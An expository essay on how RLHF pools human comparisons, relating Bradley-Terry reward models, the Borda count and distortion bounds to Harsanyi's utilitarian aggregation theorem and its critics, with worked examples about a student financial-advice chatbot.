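# Limits of Naive Utilitarian Aggregation of Elicited Preferences

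## What does it mean to aggregate elicited preferences naively?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgements. They pay people to compare, rate or label a model's answers. They then pool these judgements and adjust the model until its answers score well against them. Any choice, rating or label they collect this way is an *elicited preference*, whatever question the person was answering. *Naive aggregation* means pooling elicited preferences with equal weight and treating the result as what is best for everyone.

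Critics object on two grounds. First, a person's choice of the better of two summaries does not measure how well anyone's life is going, and neither does the sum of a thousand such choices. Second, if most people answer one way, a system that follows the pooled answers can harm or exclude those who would have answered differently. A utilitarian can make both objections, so they are not necessarily objections to utilitarianism, even though the practice counts every answer equally.

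### How developers collect the judgements

The best-documented case is OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the labour platforms Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test that partly measured how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, so opinions were filtered to some extent before they were pooled. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and about three quarters were under 35.

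The contractors mostly judged requests that someone else had written. They ranked four to nine outputs per request, which gives between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. They had to guess what the customer wanted and could not see where the answer would end up. OpenAI's written guidance listed helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as the criteria. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two outputs in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested in the evaluation guidance that contractors ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Nobody asked them whether their own lives, or the customers' lives, would go better with one model than with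 another.

The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, most comparisons went to a single labeller, so the data seldom showed which requests had divided people. Later collections record this better. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gathered 233,319 comparisons for Meta from 3,603 people in five countries, and had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts. They also found a problem that more labellers cannot fix, because people can choose only from the answers they are shown, and a model sampled in the usual way tends to offer several versions of one outlook. For example, a grieving user who wants a reply that draws on her faith cannot choose one if the model never wrote it.

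### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) converts these choices into a training signal in two steps. The developer first fits a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each response a score predicting how people would judge it. The usual assumption behind the fit is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance that a person prefers response *y* to response *y′* depends only on the gap between their scores *r*:

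$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. For each recorded comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points below. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty.

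Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and seven prefer the first. The penalty is lowest when the model predicts a 70 per cent chance of that choice, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.85. The three dissenters have narrowed the gap, and that is all that remains of them. The score carries no trace of who they were, why they disagreed, or how much it mattered to them. (With many responses in play, the scores under ideal conditions rank them as an old voting rule, the Borda count, would.)

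In the second step the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that in the ideal case the new model's probability of producing a response is proportional to the old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where β sets how hard the training pushes. In the seven-to-three case, suppose the starting model gives the two responses equally often. The trained model then gives the majority's response 70 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 98.6 per cent of the time at β = 5, where users will hardly ever see the response the minority preferred.

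Naive aggregation treats labellers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the labellers disagree. It is reasonable for an arithmetic problem, where pooling cancels out slips. But when people disagree because they value different things, fitting a single score means choosing between them. Even the noise need not cancel out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that labellers work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The method also gives equal weight to each label rather than each person, so a contractor who labels ten times as much has roughly ten times the influence.

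It is hard to tell how closely this describes current chatbots. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found that most of the detail dates from 2022 and 2023. The 2025 documents he read from OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain how the companies use human comparisons, or whether they still use any. Several developers now train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and much of the data comes from models that judge answers against written principles. Someone still has to choose those principles, and Halpern and colleagues count that choice as aggregation too, at a higher level.

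### Three kinds of preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against naive aggregation. Much of its argument depends on distinguishing different meanings of "preference". An *elicited preference* is whatever the developer collected. A *welfare preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes by how good they are for that person alone. An *all-things-considered preference* is a person's ranking once moral, legal and social considerations are included.

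Suppose a university is testing a chatbot that advises students about money. A fairly well-off student asks how to cover next term's rent and sees three replies. The first is a concise, well-organised list of private loans. The second is a rambling paragraph that explains how she could claim a hardship grant. The third describes the same grant, adds that the fund is small and exists for students with less money than she has, and suggests a payment plan instead. When asked which reply is best written, she picks the first, so that is her elicited preference. The second would leave her best off, so it ranks first in her welfare preferences. Considering everything, including the students who need the fund more, she would rather the chatbot gave the third. Her preferences are consistent because each one ranks the replies by a different standard.

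Her pick of the loan list is also what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a *goodness-of-a-kind judgement*, a judgement that something is good as a thing of its type, here a piece of writing, rather than good for someone. They hold that most comparisons in RLHF are of this sort. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, judged whether an output was a good response by the standards in their instructions. On this view, such training teaches a model the standards of a role, which is a sensible aim for a narrow task. The mistake is mainly in reading the resulting score as a measure of what people want overall or what would be good for them.

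### Welfare and the utilitarian sum

*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Economists have often used preference satisfaction as a stand-in for it. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) summarises two standard doubts about this: people can be misinformed about what they are choosing, and people with few options can learn to want little. So even a true welfare preference may be imperfect evidence of welfare.

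*Utilitarianism* holds that the right choice is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's equally. A *social welfare function* is any rule that combines each person's welfare into one score for the group, and the utilitarian version adds up everyone's welfare. Suppose 80 richer and 20 poorer students must share one version of the chatbot adviser. The four available versions would leave the students with the following welfare levels, out of 100.

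| Version | Each richer student | Each poorer student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 5 | 5,700 |
| B | 69 | 20 | 5,920 |
| C | 62 | 42 | 5,800 |
| D | 45 | 44 | 4,480 |

A utilitarian picks B, but if the students vote for whichever version is best for them, A wins by 80 to 20. Each richer student does one point better under A and each poorer student does fifteen points better under B, but the votes record only which version is better for each student. So counting people's answers equally can give a different result from counting their welfare equally, and only the latter is utilitarian. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead describes a system by its effects on each person's welfare and then applies a social welfare function to those effects. This requires knowing the effects, which pairwise comparisons do not provide.

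### The charge

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call naively utilitarian aggregation, the equal weighting of elicited preference data. They argue that it conflates judgements made for a specific task with people's welfare or overall preferences, and that it lets exclusionary majority preferences produce harmful or unjust outcomes. Their other objections to preference aggregation, including that it is computationally intractable and politically infeasible, apply mainly to a more ambitious proposal, an AI system that would optimise the preferences of all humanity.

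The paper's main illustration concerns labels for toxic or harmful text. If most labellers fail to notice some forms of demeaning or antisocial content, the paper says, a system trained on their pooled labels will almost certainly cause harm. This is plausible, but so far the argument rests on cases rather than measurement. The illustration combines both faults, since the labels are judgements about text, several steps away from anyone's welfare, and they come from a majority that the content does not target. Through such insensitivity, a majority can do a great deal of damage without holding an *exclusionary preference*, which strictly means a preference that other people be denied a good, a place or a hearing.

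Either fault can occur alone. If all the students had the same income and needs, and all preferred the tidy list of loans to the rambling account of a grant they could have claimed, there would be no minority to override, but a chatbot trained on their choices would still leave them all worse off. In the earlier example of the 80 and the 20, if the university asks the right question, which version would be best for you, and everybody answers honestly and correctly, the measurement is accurate as far as it goes. A still wins, and the poorer students end up with a welfare of 5. Better questions would fix only the first case, while changing the weights might help in the second but not in the first, where everyone gave the same answer.

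Few developers explicitly endorse naive aggregation. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they suggest giving a minority's labels more weight when a text disproportionately affects that minority. An early application of the method, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had already warned that a model can fit people's ratings even when those ratings don't capture what matters. Chalkidis found that most developers make no claim to represent "human values", with Anthropic and Alibaba as partial exceptions. But a caveat in a paper does not change the training objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's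 preferences. The charge of naive aggregation is strongest against what the procedure does by default, particularly once a company gives everybody the same model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name three families of alternatives. *Prioritarianism* holds that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Egalitarian* approaches give weight to both the amount of welfare and its distribution, and one well-known form picks the option whose worst-off person does best. *Contractualism* requires that an act or rule be justifiable to each person it affects, on grounds none could reasonably reject. This might let copyright holders veto a feature that most users would enjoy.

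A developer can adopt one of these as a rule for pooling labels without committing to the moral theory of the same name. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a decision procedure, the rule a system runs on, from a standard of rightness, the test of whether its results are good. A utilitarian could give extra weight to the people a harm falls on simply because they know more about it. A new rule also would not satisfy every critic of the old one. *Position* (2026), which also rejects preference matching as the goal of alignment, argues that the deeper problem is what people want: even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often damage a society, and a contractualist negotiation may endorse bad values if the parties hold them.

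## Why give every person's preferences equal weight?

Utilitarians were slow to argue for adding up benefits and harms across people. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify summing in particular. The economist John Harsanyi gave what is still the best-known argument for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

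The economist Amartya Sen divides utilitarianism into three claims. *Consequentialism* holds that we should judge acts and policies by their outcomes. *Welfarism* holds that we should judge outcomes only by how well people's lives go in them. *Sum-ranking* holds that we should compare outcomes by adding up people's welfare. Harsanyi's theorem is an argument for sum-ranking. Naive aggregation does something similar to sum-ranking because it adds up people's answers. It lacks consequentialism and welfarism because those answers are neither judgements of outcomes nor measures of welfare.

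### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about gambles. *Expected utility theory* gives each outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble at the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a student would most like a grant, then a loan, then no money. If the grant has a utility of 1 and no money has a utility of 0, and she is indifferent between a certain loan and a 60 per cent chance of the grant (with no money otherwise), then the loan has a utility of 0.6. Such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms: the person can compare any two gambles; if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C; mixing the same third gamble into two options does not change which one they prefer; and no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it determines their choice. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary,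 as they are for temperature.

Harsanyi imagined a planner who chooses for a group. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms, that the planner's do too, and that everybody attaches the same probabilities to the same events. He also assumed that the planner respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner, and if one gamble is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the planner prefers it. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of everyone's, with every weight above zero:

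$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$$

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with two people, Ann and Bob, and some fruit. A simplified version needs only a coin. Give Ann and Bob each a scale from 0, their worst outcome, to 1, their best. Write U(a, b) for the planner's utility when Ann's utility is *a* and Bob's is *b*, and set U(0, 0) at 0 and U(1, 1) at 1. Now compare two ways of tossing the coin. In *Together*, heads gives Ann *a* and Bob *b*, and tails gives them both 0. In *Apart*, heads gives Ann *a* and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob *b*. Either way Ann has an even chance of *a* or 0, so she is indifferent. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, so the planner must be as well:

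$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(a,b) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(0,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}U(a,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(0,b)$$

Since U(0, 0) is 0, U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b), which splits the planner's utility into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. To find Ann's part, hold Bob at 0. Ann is by definition indifferent between *a* for certain and a probability *a* of her best outcome, and Bob gets the same either way. The planner is therefore indifferent too, and U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). Call U(1, 0) Ann's weight, w₁, and U(0, 1) Bob's weight, w₂, and the result is U(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b. (The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob.)

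An egalitarian will object to the planner's indifference between Together and Apart. If *a* and *b* stand for equally good lives, and 0 for equally bad ones, Together always leaves both people equally well off, while Apart always gives one a good life and the other a bad one. Greaves notes that someone who values equality for its own sake can accept unanimity when outcomes are certain and reject it for gambles. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond attacked the planner's axioms instead. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible good, many people would rather toss a coin than give it to Ann, but a planner who maximises expected utility would not prefer the toss.

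### What makes the weights equal?

The theorem gives no reason to weight people equally. Weights of 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob satisfy every premise. Changing the units can hide these weights. If we measure Ann's utility from 0 to 0.9 and Bob's from 0 to 0.1, the planner seems to be adding them equally. So an unweighted sum of utilities means little until we have reason to think that one unit of Ann's utility is as large as one unit of Bob's.

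Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weight. An observer must choose a policy, knowing that she has an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people it affects, with that person's tastes. She maximises expected utility, and when she imagines being a given person, she ranks things as that person does. With *n* people, she has a 1/*n* chance of being each one, so she picks the policy with the highest average utility. For a fixed population, that policy also has the highest total utility.

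In the example of the student adviser, she has an 80 per cent chance of being one of the richer students. If utility matches the welfare figures, she can expect 57 under version A, 59.2 under B, 58 under C and 44.8 under D, so she chooses B. (John Rawls later put a similar chooser behind a "veil of ignorance" and argued that she would protect the worst-off position instead, a rule that Harsanyi (1975) thought would lead to absurd decisions.)

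Equal chances stop the observer from favouring anyone's identity, but she still needs a way to compare a grant received as Ann with a grant received as Bob. This requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a claim that one person's gain or level of welfare is larger than another's. Scoring every student from 0 for the worst of the four versions to 1 for the best does not give everyone's welfare the same weight. It treats the 25 points between a richer student's best and worst versions as equal to the 39 points between a poorer student's, so a point of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone richer. The totals under this scoring are 80 for A, about 84.5 for B, 73.4 for C and 20 for D. B still wins, but A now beats C, although C produces more welfare.

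In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes comparing how well off two people are from comparing how much each would gain. Someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket is comparing gains. A utilitarian needs to compare only gains, while a rule that favours the worst-off requires comparing how well off people are. To compare gains, Harsanyi proposes estimating how someone with another person's character, upbringing and experience would respond to that person's circumstances. He expects significant errors, particularly about people from very different cultures and social backgrounds, but holds that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. His warning about these errors applies to a company that pools the answers of a few dozen contractors to train a product for users around the world.

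Many economists reject comparisons of welfare between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them, using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a common unit. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, this has the awkward consequence that a more sensitive person would gain more welfare from the same rise in income. Harsanyi replied to the sceptics that anyone who satisfies his premises acts as if she had compared people's gains, whatever she thinks of such comparisons in theory. Similarly, a developer that counts every label once has settled how to trade one person's interests against another's without finding out how much either stands to gain or lose.

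### Does the utility in the theorem measure welfare?

Sen doubted that Harsanyi's theorem proved anything about utilitarianism, even if we can compare people's gains, and the economist John Weymark made the objection more precise in 1991. The utilities in the theorem come from people's attitudes to gambles. They rank outcomes in the same order as welfare does, but the differences between them may not be proportional to the differences in welfare.

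Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. A person is then indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, because 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. Adding up the students' utilities now gives about 754 for B and 760 for C. The planner satisfies every premise and picks C, even though B has the larger total welfare, so the ranking is prioritarian rather than utilitarian. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem does establish that if it is correct to be cautious about one's own welfare, it is also correct to be averse to inequality in everyone's welfare. To get utilitarianism from the theorem, we have to add that an even gamble between doubling your welfare and losing all of it is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have, which few people would accept without an argument.

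Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a formal reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015). They assume an observer who ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare and can extend that ranking to gambles while respecting Harsanyi's premises. Her ranking of risk-free outcomes then follows total welfare by assumption and a weighted sum of utilities by Harsanyi's theorem. If each person's welfare can vary independently, both can be true only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. Any other observer who satisfies the premises must then maximise a weighted sum of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that the weights may still be unequal.

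This answers Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent notion of welfare to add up. But one could instead start with an observer who adds the square roots of welfare, and the same reasoning would make utility a linear function of the square root of welfare. Which observer can satisfy the premises depends on how risk affects people's good, which was the original question. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have met Sen's objection, not to have grounded utilitarianism.

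Greaves thinks the objection lacks content. If one box is bigger than another, it may still be unclear what "twice as big" means, since it could refer to side length, face area or volume. She argues that talk of welfare was probably indeterminate in the same way before decision theory gave it a scale. On this view, Harsanyi proposed a more exact meaning for "welfare" and showed that sum-ranking, at least with weights, is true under that meaning, so he did not confuse welfare with utility. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that a related proposal by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies something he and Sen had ignored, but still does not think it rescues Harsanyi's interpretation.

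Greaves's reply is attractive, but it makes sum-ranking less informative than it sounds. If the scale of welfare comes from gambles, the welfare numbers may already include much of the extra weight a prioritarian wants to give a poor person's gains, before anyone adds them up. The reply also creates a practical problem for a developer, who would need data on people's attitudes to gambles over their own lives.

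### The premises and pooled labels

A pairwise label records which of two replies a labeller prefers, not her attitude to risk. A developer also can't safely assume that her preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research in which people answer differently when a question is framed differently, give losses extra weight, and misjudge high and low probabilities. They also argue that some values are incommensurable, so a person may have no complete ranking to report. If she has to pick a reply anyway, her choice looks like any other preference in the data.

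Training comes closest to satisfying the premise that the planner maximises expected utility, because it maximises an expected score. But it also penalises drift from the starting model, and this penalty makes a mixture of responses better under the training objective than always giving the highest-scoring one. For a planner who maximises expected utility, a mixture is never better than the best response in it.

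The premise that people share the same beliefs fails more seriously, and this matters even if everyone reports their welfare preferences honestly. Suppose a chatbot could steer Ann and Bob into a joint savings scheme that will favour one of them, depending on a pending court ruling. The winner will gain 10 points of welfare and the loser will lose 20. Each is 80 per cent sure that the ruling will go their way, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. Both want the scheme, but only because they hold beliefs that cannot both be right, and it is certain to lower their combined welfare by 10 points. Greaves mentions an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. Labels mix tastes with factual beliefs, since a labeller may prefer a medical answer because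 she wrongly believes that it is accurate.

Pooling usually respects unanimity among the labellers, since the reward model tends to score a response higher if they all prefer it. But labellers can agree about the prose and still all be worse off, as with the tidy list of loans. Unanimity also has to cover everyone affected. Harsanyi's planner gives each person a weight above zero, but someone who has never labelled anything has no weight in the pool unless a labeller happens to answer as she would. If one version of the chatbot is better for her and no different for the labellers, their answers give the developer no reason to choose it.

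Harsanyi's argument therefore doesn't support weighting labels equally, but that doesn't make equal weights wrong. A developer may keep them because they are simple, or because it trusts nobody to choose better ones. Those are reasons for adopting a procedure, which a utilitarian will judge by its effects.

### What a utilitarian can say against naive aggregation

Moral philosophers used the distinction between a standard of rightness (the test of results) and a decision procedure (the rule for choosing) to defend consequentialism long before Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied it to AI. In 1984 Peter Railton argued that constantly calculating consequences may lead to worse ones, for example by damaging a person's friendships, so a good consequentialist may often have to decide in some other way.

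A utilitarian can therefore reject pooled labels without giving up utilitarianism. By her own standard, the students' vote for version A is a bad procedure because it loses 220 points of welfare. But she should let them vote if finding out how much each student stood to gain would reduce welfare by more than 220 points, perhaps because long interviews would delay a useful service. Similar reasoning supports pooled labels on low-stakes questions of style, where a mistake does little harm and better evidence would take a lot of effort to collect.

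This is a good reply to the complaint that developers confuse task-specific answers with welfare. Utilitarians have more reason than most to care about that confusion, because their theory depends on measuring the right thing. The reply also handles some cases in which a majority overrides a minority. A utilitarian would object to A as firmly as anyone, because the richer students gain 80 points in total while the poorer students lose 300.

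The reply is weaker when the majority's preference is hostile, because the satisfaction people take in excluding others could count as welfare in the sum. Harsanyi left antisocial preferences out of his calculation, and *Interpersonal Comparison of Welfare Based on Harsanyi's Equiprobability Model* lists them among the standard difficulties for his account.

It is weaker still when a minority loses heavily and the total goes up. Moving from B to C would give the poorer students 22 points each, or 440 in all, while the richer students would lose 7 points each, or 560. A utilitarian would therefore stay with B, however carefully she has measured. A critic who prefers C is objecting to sum-ranking, so better data will not satisfy him. The poorer students also cannot count on the utilitarian to prefer B to A. Each richer student is one point better off under A, so if there were more than 300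 of them and still only 20 poorer students, A would have the higher total and the utilitarian would agree with the vote.

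## What does training on pooled comparisons actually maximise?

To follow utilitarianism, a developer would have to add up how much each person gains or loses from a response. Fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons instead adds up how often a response wins when people compare it with other responses. The two sums can rank the same responses differently, and how much they differ depends largely on whether people's choices reflect how much they have at stake.

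### One person's choices and everybody's

Take one person, *i*, and let $u_i(y)$ stand for how well off she would be with response *y*. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for her, the chance that she prefers *y* to *y′* is

$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u_i(y)-u_i(y')]\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the two responses are equally good for her and approaches 0 or 1 as the difference in her welfare grows. β measures how sharply her choices respond to that difference, and is unrelated to the earlier β, which stood for the strength of training. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 1 and two responses differ by a tenth of that range. At β = 10 she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 100 she picks it almost always.

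With enough choices from her alone, a developer could work backwards from these frequencies to the gaps in her welfare. The standard method instead fits one score, *r*, to everyone's choices by minimising the pooled loss

$$L(r)=\sum \log\big(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\big)$$

This is the same total penalty as before, with $y^+$ for the response the labeller chose and $y^-$ for the one she rejected. Because it weights comparisons rather than people, a labeller who makes more comparisons has more influence, particularly on the kinds of question she labels. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted score as the utility of a "mythical user", a single person whose preferences would best explain choices that came from many people. Training on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, does not avoid this. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the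 best-known such method, still implicitly fits a single reward, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average chance that a response beats another from the same set. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

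We can think of the scores as tournament ratings. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929 while studying tournament results, according to Halpern and colleagues. If the current ratings predict that a player will win 50 of her games and she actually wins 60, raising her rating improves the fit. If she wins only 40, lowering it does. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only when every player's predicted wins equal her actual wins.

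The model gives the higher-rated of two players a better chance against any given opponent, so it predicts more total wins for her. Since predicted and actual totals match, she must have won more. The ratings therefore order players by total wins, which for responses is the Borda count order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a person who always picks whatever is better for her contributes to a response's count according to the share of the other responses that she likes less. The method therefore adds up each response's positions in people's rankings. Moving a response up one place in someone's ranking counts the same whether the difference to her life is trivial or enormous.

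This measure favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide people. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda rewards blandness. The effect can be large. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues used options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everybody. Those above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so their average value was still their own number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which gives an option with an average value of 0.9 the same score as one worth 0.4.

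### The Pell Grant and the student adviser

Siththaranjan and colleagues open their paper with an invented example. A company builds a chatbot to help American high-school students apply to college, and trains it on customers' feedback. Some of the questions ask whether students want information about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the poorer ones, who need the information to see how they could afford college. The students' income affects their answers, but the reward model never receives it as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such a missing variable *hidden context*.

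The adviser shared by 80 richer and 20 poorer students is a numerical example of a similar case. Version A omits the hardship grant, B mentions it, C explains it fully, and D dwells on it so much that it crowds out other advice. Each student compares the versions by asking which would be better for her.

If every student always picks the version that is better for her, A beats each of the others by 80 to 20. B beats C and D by the same margin, and C beats D. No set of scores can reproduce all six results. If A's lead over B is large enough to predict 80 to 20, and B has the same lead over C, the model has to predict 94 to 6 between A and C. The fit can match each version's total wins, and A has the most.

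The table shows each version's mean welfare and the share of comparisons it wins against the other three. It covers one case where students' choices are certain and two where they are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with welfare divided by 100.

| Version | Welfare (richer, poorer) | Mean welfare | Wins, certain choices | Wins, β = 10 | Wins, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 5 | 57.0 | 80% | 58.6% | 50.8% |
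| B | 69, 20 | 59.2 | 60% | 61.6% | 51.5% |
| C | 62, 42 | 58.0 | 40% | 55.2% | 51.1% |
| D | 45, 44 | 44.8 | 20% | 24.7% | 46.7% |

When choices are certain, A comes first, as it did when the students voted, even though B has the highest mean welfare.

At β = 10, B beats A by about 54 to 46 and also has the highest Borda score. A richer student with one point at stake picks A over B only 52.5 per cent of the time, while a poorer student with fifteen points at stake picks B 82 per cent of the time. The richer students' choices nearly cancel out, so the poorer students' more consistent choices decide the result.

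Everyone's welfare and the training method are the same in these cases. The only change is that the students have become less consistent, which lets the developer infer something about how much they care. If everyone became a more reliable judge of her own interests, the pooled data would contain less of this information. At β = 100, A beats B again, by 58 to 42.

Even at β = 10 the ranking isn't utilitarian, because A finishes above C, which has the higher mean welfare. This happens because the S-shaped curve flattens as the probability of picking the better version nears 100 per cent. A poorer student has 15 points at stake between A and B and 37 between A and C, but her chance of picking the better version rises only from 82 to 98 per cent. At β = 1 all the stakes fall on the nearly straight middle of the curve, and the order matches mean welfare.

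A developer who infers intensity from noise has to assume that people waver because little is at stake, but they may waver for other reasons. A poorer student who has never heard of the grant might pick between A and B almost at random even though the answer matters a great deal to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. These assumptions are reasonable when labellers make similar mistakes on every response. They fail for the Pell Grant, because the value of information about the grant depends on a student's income in a way that the value of general advice does not.

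### How much welfare can the method lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the potential loss with a quantity called *distortion*. They give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, then divide the highest average utility any model could have achieved by the average utility of the model the method produces. The distortion is the largest value this ratio can reach across all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best result, and a distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had. Because distortion describes the worst case, the ratio for a particular population can be much lower. Choosing A for the students instead of B gives a ratio of 59.2 to 57.0, or 1.04.

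Some loss is unavoidable. If each user contributes a single comparison, and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 10. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose choices hide its interests. With β = 10, it could look like this. For 9 per cent of users, one response is worth 1 and every other response is worth nothing. For the remaining 91 per cent, that response is worth nothing and every other is worth 0.02. The minority practically always picks its favourite, while the majority picks it 45 per cent of the time, so overall it wins about half its comparisons. All the other pairs split evenly too. The minority's favourite has five times the average utility of anything else, and no amount of data of this kind would single it out.

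The bend in the curve causes the loss here as well. The minority cares 50 times as much as the majority, but its choice probabilities are only ten times as far from 50%. If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the stakes, average win rates would follow average utility and the problem would disappear. Gölz and colleagues cite an earlier linear model in which each person votes for one option, choosing each with probability equal to her utility for it. The number of votes an option receives is then an unbiased estimate of its total utility.

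RLHF can have higher distortion than the unavoidable minimum. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, or 25 at β = 10, and that for large β it is at least roughly β. RLHF then always achieves some fraction of the possible welfare, but the guarantee weakens as people choose more consistently, and Borda has no guarantee if choices are perfectly consistent.

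The drift penalty can make the worst case grow exponentially with β. Suppose the possible responses are *a*, *b* and *c*. A large majority likes *c* best and slightly likes *a*, while a tiny minority likes only *b*. Most of the comparisons involve *c*, which the starting model hardly ever produces. Both *a* and *b* usually lose to *c*, but the minority's support can give *b* a slightly better record than *a*. The drift penalty keeps training from moving to *c*, so it settles on *b*, although *a* has a far higher average utility. Direct comparisons of *a* with *b* would have shown this, but the data contain too few to affect the scores. The example requires the compared responses to be very different from what the starting model writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses match the model's own.

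The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes. The top model could in principle be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues find no limit on the loss for some ways of choosing which pairs of models to compare.

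### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces scores with a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Versions of the chatbot then compete by answering the same prompts, and training aims for a chatbot that no rival would beat more than half the time.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this approximates a rule from voting theory called a *maximal lottery*. The rule gives each option a probability, chosen so that the lottery wins at least as often as it loses against any other lottery over the same options. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. If majorities of Ana, Bob and Carla prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red by equal margins, each colour gets a one-third chance.

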